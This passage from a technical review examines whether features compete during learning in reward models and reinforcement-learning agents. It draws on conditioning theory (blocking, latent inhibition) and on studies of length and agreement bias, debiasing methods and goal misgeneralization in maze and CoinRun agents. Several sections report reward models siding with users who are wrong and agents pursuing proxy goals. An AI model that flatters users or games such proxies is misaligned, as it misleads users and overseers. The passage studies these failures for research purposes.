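Qiao then trained networks on a task in which half the cues had changing outcomes and the other half had stable outcomes obscured by noise. At a noise level of 0.35, PH-attention scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759, a difference that could easily be chance. A version given information on which cues were stable gained 0.072, so separate learning rates were useful. PH-attention could not find these rates because noise also produces large errors, so it could not tell from the size of an error whether the outcome had changed. With the noise reduced to 0.10 and a slower record of past errors, PH-attention beat DeltaNet in all ten paired runs, but by only 0.0033, about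 14% of the possible gain.

The equations also imply that PH-attention has no latent inhibition. In Pearce and Hall's rule, only cues that are present lose associability. In PH-attention, every feature's record fades equally, whether the feature is present or absent, and the model compares each record with the average. A cue that has appeared without error is therefore treated the same as one that has never appeared.

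The next table compares the rules. The Mackintosh and Pearce-Kaye-Hall entries match the simulations by Fixman and colleagues, and the others follow from the equations.

| Rule | Learning rate after exposure with no outcome | Learning rate after unrelated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, linear model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mackintosh, extended | Unchanged | Lower |
| Pearce-Kaye-Hall | Lower | Lower, but less so |
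| Kalman filter | Lower | Equally low |
| IDBD | Unchanged | Lower |
| Adam | Unchanged | Lower for a while |
| PH-attention, positive slope | Unchanged | Higher |

### Pretraining and invariance training

During pretraining, a language model is exposed to correctness, length and politeness in billions of sentences before anyone rewards them. This is not equivalent to exposure without reward, because these features have outcomes in pretraining: they help to predict the next word. The network learns to represent them, which usually makes them easier to learn about later. Reward models also inherit biases from pretraining, which may favour some features over others from the start.

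One recent experiment comes closer to withholding reward. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on their own answers to mathematics problems, treating every answer as equally good, and then introduced rewards for correct answers. Across six models, average accuracy ended 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher than in models rewarded throughout. This result is the opposite of latent inhibition and resembles latent learning, in which rats that have explored a maze without food learn quickly once food appears.

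The evidence for a benefit is modest. The largest gain was 3.1 points averaged over six benchmarks, and more than half of it came from three more correct answers on a 30-question competition. The first phase also trained the model, raising the probability of its own answers. Because this changed the whole model, the experiment cannot show whether any particular feature became easier or harder to reward.

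Invariance training is a better candidate for slowing later learning about a feature. Developers train a network to produce the same internal representation when some property of the input changes, such as the colour of a picture or the wording of a sentence. If this shrinks a feature to a tenth of its former scale, a linear scoring head trained by plain gradient descent will learn the feature's contribution 100 times more slowly, because the learning speed is proportional to the square of the scale. If the network discards the feature completely, the head cannot learn it at all. The result may look like latent inhibition, but it is caused by a weaker input and requires training that penalises differences in the feature, rather than exposure alone.

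### A direct test

No one appears to have published a direct test of latent inhibition in a reward model or value function. A suitable experiment could use a feature that a program can add or remove without changing the rest of an answer, such as a closing line that names a source. Four copies of the same model would receive different first phases:

| Group | First phase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
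| Exposed | Pairs that differ in the feature, all marked as ties | Exposure with no outcome |
| Control | The same number of tied pairs, without the feature | Equal training, no exposure |
| Unrelated | Pairs that differ in the feature, with random winners | Learned irrelevance |
| Negative | Pairs in which the answer with the feature loses | Conditioned inhibition |

All four models would then train on the same comparisons, in which the answer with the feature wins. The experimenter would frequently measure how much the feature raises the score, using pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. If latent inhibition occurs, the exposed model should learn more slowly than the control. In a summation test at the start of this second phase, adding the feature to answers that already have another rewarded feature should not lower their scores.

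The confounds in human studies suggest further controls. The second phase should include other features that are new to every group, so that the control model does not see one new feature among familiar ones. Byrom and colleagues also propose mixing the trials without an outcome into the second phase. If that slows learning just as much, the pooled evidence is enough to explain the effect. Repeating the experiment once with Adam's running averages kept and once with them reset would show whether the optimizer causes the slowdown.

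If a deep network's initial scores happen to depend on the feature, tied pairs may also teach the network to ignore it. The experimenter could check for this by freezing the exposed and control networks after the first phase and training a new linear scoring head on the feature in each. If both heads learn equally fast, the exposed network has kept the feature in usable form, and any slowing in the full model must come from how its weights change. If only the exposed network's head is slow, the first phase has weakened the network's representation of the feature.

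## Evidence from reward models of proxies displacing quality

A reward model may favour long answers simply because the people who labelled its training data did. It then fits the labels accurately, and what it learned about correctness may be unaffected. Competition is the stronger claim that the model learned less about correctness because length predicted the same labels.

Testing whether length displaces correctness requires two reward models whose training differs only in whether length predicts the labels. If the model trained with uninformative length separates correct from incorrect answers of equal length more accurately, then length displaced correctness in the other model.

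Researchers more often take a trained reward model, remove or neutralise the proxy, and test how well the model still judges quality. This separates two kinds of failure. Without the proxy, a model that had learned the intended feature but gave the proxy more weight will judge quality well, whereas one that never learned the feature will do no better than chance.

Neither result proves or rules out competition. A network may fail to learn a feature because the feature is too hard for it, even without a proxy. Overshadowing also usually weakens a feature without erasing it. In the earlier linear example, the intended feature still contributed a tenth of the prediction when the proxy was three times as large. That would be enough to rank every pair correctly if the two answers differed only in the intended feature.

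### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for comparisons that reward models can get right only after training on them. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets, with each comparison appearing in 20 of the subsets. They measured memorisation as the average probability the models gave to the person's choice when they had trained on the comparison, minus the average when they had not.

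The researchers then described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They trained a small network to predict the scores from these features and from information about the users and conversations. The network explained 52% of the variation in the held-out scores in one dataset and 38% in the other. For memorisation, it explained 39% and 33% of the variation, respectively.

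When people had chosen the longer or more complex answer, the models tended to predict the choice without having seen the pair in training, but they relied more on having seen it when people had chosen the simpler answer. In the PRISM dataset, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had a brief winning answer, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models readily favoured answers that complied, and memorised the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

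This looks like gradient starvation, where length explains the ordinary pairs and the models learn little that generalizes from the rest. They seem to have memorized, as individual exceptions, many of the pairs where the shorter answer was better, although their large errors on those pairs could have taught them what made the shorter answers better.

The same pattern could arise without competition. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and nothing else in the data predicts the winner, even the best possible predictor would favour the longer answer every time. It would get the exceptions wrong when they were held out, and get them right in training only by memorising them. Verhoeven and colleagues had no models trained without the length cue, and they describe their results as associations, not causes.

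The reward models also memorised incidental details of how each dataset was collected. Twenty-one language models wrote the answers in PRISM, and which one wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. In the second dataset, the reward models memorised preferences from a group of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

The models memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer more than pairs in which the choice was close. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because memorisation would be most useful for close choices. The training loss for PRISM used the strength of each preference, which may have directly produced the result. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in the second dataset, where the models never received those strengths.

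### Judgement that a proxy outweighs

*One Bias After Another* comes closer to separating a feature that was learned but outweighed from one that was never learned. It tested four recent reward models near the top of the public rankings and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. In the most revealing experiment, the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model already scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model's scores favored that answer.

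| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The four recent models favored the user's answer far more often when it was correct, so correctness still affected their scores. But when a model ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion from the user, adding a wrong suggestion reversed that ranking in 24% to 58% of cases. In those cases, agreement with the user outweighed a judgement of correctness the model had already learned.

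DeBERTa favored agreement with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. Correctness seems to have had almost no influence on its preferences, and some questions may have passed the filter through lucky guesses.

Expressions of doubt gave a similar result. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged the model's internal representations of hedged answers and of direct answers separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each representation before passing it to the scoring head.

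The correction raised accuracy on correct but hedged answers. It also made models respond sensibly to hedging, preferring the direct version where they had ranked the plain answers correctly and the hedged version where they had ranked them wrongly. The scoring head could do this only if the representation still carried information about correctness after the subtraction.

Length is the one case in which a model appears not to have learned the intended feature. In the mathematics test described earlier, incorrect answers averaged 184 words, concise correct answers 171 and wordy correct answers 477. DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy but performed at chance when it was concise, so the model showed no sign of recognising correct mathematics when lengths were roughly matched.

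DeBERTa might have learned more mathematics from data in which length was uninformative, or it might have been unable to learn mathematics from any preference data. Network size is probably not the only reason, since the smallest Skywork model is similar in size and does respond to correctness. However, the two models also differ in pretraining and preference data.

Removing the length direction revealed little hidden ability to judge quality. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length on *RewardBench 2* fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over all five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. On mathematics problems with 64 candidate answers each, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 62.1% of the time before the correction and 62.8% after it. Four of the five models had already received training meant to reduce length bias, so these averages provide little evidence about a model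 with a strong preference for long answers.

### Taking length out of the score

The RM-Bench benchmark makes the distinction easier to measure. It pairs better answers with worse ones and varies their style, so that the better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style in Normal pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. Accuracy on Normal pairs therefore measures how well a reward model judges quality without cues from style.

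Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used it in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* to compare several corrections that leave the reward model's weights unchanged. One existing method fits a curve to the relationship between score and length, then subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. The table shows its effect on two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion).

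| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

GRM behaved almost exactly as expected if length outweighs quality in its scores. Before the correction, its accuracy on Hard pairs was below chance. Afterwards, its accuracy was about 70% regardless of the responses' styles, close to its original accuracy on Normal pairs. It had learned enough about quality to reach 70%, but the influence of length had lowered its accuracy on Hard pairs and raised it on Easy ones.

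The correction did not raise Normal accuracy, so length bias was not overriding a correct preference in the remaining 30% of pairs. Either GRM never learned what distinguishes the answers in those pairs, or some other bias overrides what it learned. Competition during training could have caused these errors, but a correction applied after training can't show whether it did.

The correction went too far for FsfairX, which then scored plain answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the same method to the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts of one test set together. But among answers to the same prompt, the four recent models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before,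 in the opposite direction. The pooled figure was therefore misleading, because reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt.

Shinoda and colleagues proposed a more selective correction. They found the neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or word overlap with the prompt, and fixed each at its median value. The method assumes that a small set of neurons carries the bias and little else. It edited fewer than 2% of neurons and mostly preserved Easy accuracy, but Hard accuracy barely changed, from 45.7% to 47.6% in GRM and from 49.8% to 49.0% in FsfairX. Either much of the preference for style depends on other neurons, or the procedure selected too few neurons to edit.

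Agreement with the user was also hard to correct. In *One Bias After Another*, subtracting a direction for it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong. A reward model can thus encode the correct answer and still have no simple edit that makes the score depend on it.

These results favour the explanation that proxies outweigh quality in recent reward models, at least on questions with a checkable answer. DeBERTa's results on mathematics fit the other explanation better.

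### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

In conditioning, removing a strong cue can increase learning about a weaker one. Scimeca and colleagues saw this in image networks, which learned about scale once colour no longer predicted the label. Lamparth and colleagues describe a seemingly similar effect in language models, which they call reward bias substitution.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise the score of a Skywork reward model, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. In some runs they subtracted a penalty for each token of the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

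| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and neither did the rate at which the model gave in when a user disagreed. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

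The resemblance to conditioning is superficial. An animal's weaker cue gains strength through new prediction errors, whereas here the reward model's weights stayed fixed and the language model's behaviour changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting one feature's linear contribution from a reward leaves the reward's reliance on every other feature unchanged, as measured on the data used to estimate those contributions.

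A simple version of their mathematics shows how. Let a language model's answers vary in length and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with correlation ρ between them. The reward gives a points per unit of length and b per unit of confidence, and a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. Training then moves average confidence to

(b + ρa) / β

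Removing the reward for length changes this to b/β. If longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5) and a and β are both 1, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation although b is unchanged, because the reward for length had been lowering confidence.

This may be roughly what happened in the experiment, since short answers leave less room for hedging. But the researchers chose a fixed length penalty rather than estimating the reward model's bias, so the penalty could have directly penalized useful detail, which would also reduce factual accuracy. One could test for release from overshadowing by retraining the reward model on data in which length no longer predicted the labels and measuring whether it relied more on confidence.

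Substitution still makes it harder to judge whether a repair has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repaired reward model can have identical scores on every benchmark of fixed answers, yet improve one language model and make another worse. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none measured enough of the resulting language model's behaviour to rule out a shift to other biases.

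### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from pretraining, before the model is trained on any human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

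Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that one developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while its Llama-based model, trained on the same comparisons, favoured "Freedom". Across the ten models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The language models already showed the same difference before any reward training, in the probabilities they gave to these words.

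Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. They used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from one dataset, or 77,000 from another. More data reduced the gap between the two families, whichever dataset it came from, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce it substantially.

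Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models, from the same GRM series as the one Shinoda and colleagues corrected, still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve that model's preferences.

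In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed quickly and then stopped changing about a third of the way through. The models made two passes over the data, so they were still seeing new comparisons at that point.

Calling this blocking would be a mistake, because Christian and colleagues measured how long an initial preference lasted, not whether it kept the model from learning anything else. A new reward model also has an untrained scoring head, so its errors on human comparisons are large at first, whereas blocking requires small errors.

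The simpler explanation is that the model starts with this difference and the training data do little to correct it. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights only along directions spanned by the training examples. Comparisons between chatbot answers probably seldom set freedom against love, so much of the initial difference remains. Adding more comparisons helps because more of them happen to contrast the two.

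An inherited preference can still cause blocking if it agrees with the labels. Suppose the winning answers in a new dataset all mention personal freedom and cite a source. A Llama-based model might already favour many of the winners, leaving less error from which to learn about sources. If it then learned less about sources than a Gemma-based model, and the reverse happened when the winners mentioned love instead, that would be good evidence of blocking by an inherited preference.

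*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) gives a reason to doubt that such blocking is usually severe. It compared two DeBERTa reward models from the same developer, one trained on three datasets about answering and summarising, and the other on those plus the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. It estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, and the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

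Harmlessness became the stronger influence despite an existing preference for eloquence. But there was no control without that preference, so harmlessness might have risen further in its absence. And if the developer mixed the four datasets together, the second model had no existing preference for eloquence when it began learning about harmlessness.

Revel and colleagues also show why a reward model's mistakes are a poor measure of what it failed to learn. The second model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but some of these apparent mistakes are probably due to doubtful labels. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers independently, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong.

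### Repairs during training

Correcting a reward model after training works only if the model has already learned to judge quality. Changing how the model is trained can work even if it has not, because this alters what it learns from each comparison.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, assume that developers can list and measure the proxies in advance. Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), measures attributes such as length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate others, such as flattery. Two terms added to the loss then discourage the reward model from using these attributes.

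The first addition is a kernel, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 when two answers have similar attributes and close to 0 when they differ widely. The method subtracts a multiple of the kernel from the score gap, so a pair matched on the proxies needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. This shifts learning towards pairs that the proxies cannot explain, much as decorrelated data would. The shift is slight because the multiple never exceeds 0.1, which under the Bradley-Terry loss increases the error on a matched pair by at most about 10%.

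The second addition penalises any correlation between the scores and each attribute within a training batch. It probably has a larger effect than the first. It assumes that a good reward would be uncorrelated with every attribute on the list, which is doubtful because the attributes include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness.

The trained model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model on a Llama network of the same size. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but its accuracy was 90.6% on Easy pairs, 76.3% on Normal pairs and 46.9% on Hard ones. A model whose scores did not depend on style would do about equally well on all three. Style may still have decided many individual pairs despite the low correlations across the whole benchmark, as happened with the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues tested. Formatting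 also varies in RM-Bench, and Ye and colleagues do not list it among their attributes.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make a different assumption: that a comparison does harm when the reward model's present preference depends on surface features. Before training, they use simple rules to make altered versions of each winning answer, with the same content but neutral formatting, wording or tone. During training, they repeatedly check how far the alteration changes the gap between the winning and losing answers. The more it changes, the less the comparison counts:

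weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If removing bold text from the winning answer shrinks its lead over the losing answer from 2.0 to 1.6, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the comparison keeps 60% of its weight. If the altered answer scores below the losing one, a further penalty applies.

The formula applies the further penalty even when the original winning answer already scored below the losing one. This is a weakness because it can reduce the weight of pairs in which the model wrongly ranks a short correct answer below a long incorrect one, and such pairs are among the most useful for learning about correctness.

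Despite this, the method improved accuracy. The table shows RM-Bench results for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, including versions that measured sensitivity only once.

| Training method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Sensitivity measured before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Sensitivity measured once, after a warm-up | 90.0% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
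| Sensitivity measured throughout | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, made the model worse than standard training did. Liu and colleagues explain that reliance on shortcuts emerges during training, so early measurements pick out the wrong comparisons. This fits the idea that an easy feature takes over as learning proceeds. But the scoring head has learned nothing about preferences before training, so weights based on its scores may be little better than random, and random weights could also make the model worse.

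Normal accuracy, the most informative figure, rose from 74.4% to 78.2%, and from 76.6% to 78.0% in a larger model built on Qwen3-8B. Style does not help on these pairs, so the reward models had apparently become better at judging quality itself. Subtracting length after training, by contrast, had slightly lowered Normal accuracy in both GRM and FsfairX. This difference would be expected if a proxy weakens learning about quality during training, because a later correction that removes the proxy's influence cannot supply the missing learning.

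Of these results, this one comes closest to showing competition, but it has other possible explanations. *DynaCF* may give less weight to comparisons with unreliable labels, which would help even if no features competed. It also measures sensitivity in raw score units, so as scores spread out during training, it reduces the weight of many comparisons and may act partly as a lower learning rate. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen comparisons would test the second explanation. Training the same Qwen3 model on pairs matched for length and formatting would test competition directly, by showing how well the model can learn to judge quality when style doesn't predict which response is preferred.

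## Evidence from agents and value functions trained in stages

Reinforcement learning agents allow a more direct test of blocking than existing work on reward models, because an experimenter can choose which features the first stage of training rewards and then add a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young did this and found that agents learn less about a new feature when it appears with one that already earned reward in the first stage. No closer test of blocking in trained agents appears to have been published.

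### Maze agents with one or two goals

Each agent moved through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, which it received as images. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The agents were convolutional networks trained with PPO for 3 million steps in each stage.

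Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, all red or black. This gave 96 two-stage agents, and 108 agents in total including the original 12.

To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, which included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals. They used the results to give every object an Elo score, as in chess, which is a form of the Bradley-Terry model. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The preferences were fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded a choice between two goals. A feature's value is the average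 score of all the objects that have it.

The single-stage agents showed something like overshadowing. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across all the agents, shape mattered more than colour. The cross had the largest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the smallest. But every coloured object in the maze also had a shape, so there was no agent trained on red alone for comparison.

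Preferences learned in the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in matched agents never trained on it. Nothing in the second stage discouraged these preferences, because the old goal no longer appeared.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Of the 96 two-stage agents, 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature and 48 had goals that shared none. On average, new features in the second goal scored much lower among the agents whose goals shared a feature.

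Longer training alone cannot explain the weak learning about crosses, because the control agents, whose goals shared nothing, had also spent 3 million steps on another goal.

The learning curves suggest a reason. An agent's reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. In some runs it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent collects the reward from the start of the second stage, so it has little error to learn from.

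### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also built a small model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. In the simplest version, each feature has a fixed salience sᵢ and a weight wᵢ that changes with training. An object's value V is the sum of sᵢwᵢ over its features, and σ(V) is the probability that the agent reaches the object when it is the only object available.

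The model imitates training by raising the weights to increase σ(V), with a bonus of strength τ for keeping the outcome uncertain. The update to the weight of each feature in the goal is proportional to

(1 − τV) σ(V) (1 − σ(V)) sᵢ

The first factor works as a prediction error. It is positive while V is below 1/τ, zero when V equals 1/τ, and the same for every feature in the goal. The update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an outcome of size 1/τ, apart from the two middle factors, which slow learning when the agent almost always or almost never reaches the goal. Brown and Young point out the resemblance and note that their model predicts blocking and overshadowing.

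The full version replaces the saliences with a matrix S, so that training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. If φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the goal's features, the value is φ·Sw. Training to convergence on that goal changes the weights to

w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This is a projection, meaning that it moves the weights the shortest distance that brings the goal's value to 1/τ, just as gradient descent found the nearest solution in the earlier squared-error example. Each further stage projects the weights again from where the last stage left them.

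The next table applies the formula with equal saliences, no effects between features, weights that start at zero, and a target value of 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

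Training on the red diamond gives red a value of 0.5, so the red cross starts the second stage halfway to its target. Red and the cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so the cross ends at 0.25. This is half the value it would get without the first stage, so the blocking index is 0.5. The diamond keeps its value because it is absent from the second stage.

The table also predicts that the order of the goals matters only when they share a feature. Brown and Young found this pattern by comparing pairs of agents trained in opposite orders. When the goals shared a feature, the cross was often worth much less if it came in the second goal than in the first, but order had no strong effect otherwise.

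The parameters fitted to the agents give a similar result. When each stage runs to convergence with those parameters, the cross gains 0.99 in the second stage if the first goal was a red diamond and 2.14 if it was a blue diamond. The gain is again about half as large after the red diamond. The final values differ more, at 0.28 and 1.55, because features start below zero in the fitted model. These figures were calculated for this report from the published parameters, not measured in agents.

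### Comparison with Kamin's design

Kamin trained his rats on the noise alone before he added the light. In the maze, the first stage trains a compound, because red always comes with a shape. The diamond gains part of the value that red would otherwise have gained, so more prediction error remains to train the cross. If red had reached a value of 1 on its own, the cross would have gained nothing.

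If features do not affect one another, the formula gives a simple result:

blocking index = s²(red) / (s²(red) + s²(diamond))

The predicted index is red's share of the value after the first stage, and it does not depend on the salience of the cross. The fitted squared saliences are 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, so the index is 0.56 when red is the shared colour and 0.31 when black is. Black should therefore block a new shape less than red does.

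An experimenter could come closer to Kamin's design by using red objects of several shapes in the first stage. With equal saliences, training on n shapes together gives red a value of n/(n + 1). Three shapes would raise the expected index from 0.5 to 0.75.

The maze experiment meets several conditions on the earlier checklist for trained models. Agents can learn to pursue crosses, and the control agents received a first stage of equal length. But Brown and Young did not vary the length of the first stage or change the reward to see whether learning returned. They also measured only behaviour, so a blocked agent might represent crosses without pursuing them.

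### How much the order of training explains

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions on a larger set of 298 agents. The additional agents had trained in mazes that also contained an unrewarded object. Directional accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model predicts the preferred object, and the loss measures the gap between predicted and observed choices.

| Model | Directional accuracy | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to single-stage agents |
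|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 87.7% | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 87.1% | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Sees only the last stage | 77.3% | 0.204 | 0.264 |

Leaving out the first stage lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. Including the order of the stages improves accuracy by only 0.6 points. It also makes little difference to loss, except when the models must predict two-stage agents from single-stage ones.

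A model that ignores training order can still include competition between features. If an agent trains on the red diamond and the red cross together, the assumptions behind the table of values give red 0.67 and each shape 0.33, so the cross still ends below 0.5. High accuracy from such a model is therefore good evidence that features compete, but weak evidence for blocking, which also requires the feature trained earlier to end with the higher value.

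Overall accuracy is not a sensitive test of order, though, because order should matter only when goals share a feature, and even then only for some pairs of test objects. Comparing agents trained in opposite orders gives better evidence. The cross often had a higher value when it came first than when it came second, although the more recent goal might be expected to have more influence.

Brown and Young used the same network architecture and training algorithm for every agent, and trained each agent in at most two stages with only one random seed.

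### Variation between seeds

Agents with identical training can have different preferences. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, suggesting that they had learned more about colour than shape.

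In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

This is probably because a screen makes yellow from red and green light, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel. One that relies on green will also pursue a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. Which channel an agent uses depends partly on chance. With a black background, the agents split about evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green lines. However, this preference explained only 56% of the variation in how they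 chose between the gem and a red line, so the channels are only part of the explanation.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young's averages combine many agents, so they are unlikely to depend on one unusual seed. Individual results, such as that of the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, could differ on a second run.

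A within-subjects design, in which the same learner receives both the blocked cue and its control, would reduce this problem. Fixman and colleagues simulated such a design for conditioning. A maze agent could first train on a red diamond, then on a mixture of red pluses and blue rings. If red blocks learning about the plus, the agent should value pluses less than rings. The two shapes have nearly equal salience in the fitted model, and swapping them in half the agents would cancel any remaining difference.

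### How value functions spread a proxy's value

PPO trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic, which is a value function that estimates future reward. The actor's update depends on how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. If a proxy already leads the critic to predict the full reward, the actor also learns little when the reward arrives.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats a conditioned cue as a state and the learned expectation of food as that state's value. Blocking requires two cues that are present together and share a prediction error, so each cue has to be one feature of a state. A value function that stores a separate number for every state cannot show blocking between features.

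In temporal-difference learning, an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it. Suppose a proxy makes the critic overrate a state by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the state immediately before it is too high by 0.9, the target two states back by 0.81, and the target three states back by 0.73. This happens even if the earlier states don't contain the proxy. The error enters the values learned for their own features, and some of it may remain until the agent revisits those states after the critic has corrected the proxy's value.

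Timing can also reverse blocking. Suppose a light has a value of 1 because a reward of 1 always follows it. If a tone is then added that starts at the same moment as the light, the error is zero and the tone gains no value. If the tone instead starts one step before the light and continues through it, nothing yet predicts reward at that first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error there is 0.9, so the tone gains value. When the light then appears, the two values add up to more than 1, so both fall. With repeated training, the tone ends at 0.9 and the light at 0.1.

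The earlier cue has displaced one that the learner already knew. This result comes from the equations for a linear value function, not from trained agents. An experiment on blocking in a critic should therefore present both cues at the same time, because a new cue that comes earlier could escape blocking even though the critic's features compete.

### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

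Langosco and colleagues examined an actor and its critic separately in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

Across 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

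To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic assigned its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, whereas the critic had learned that being at the wall is valuable.

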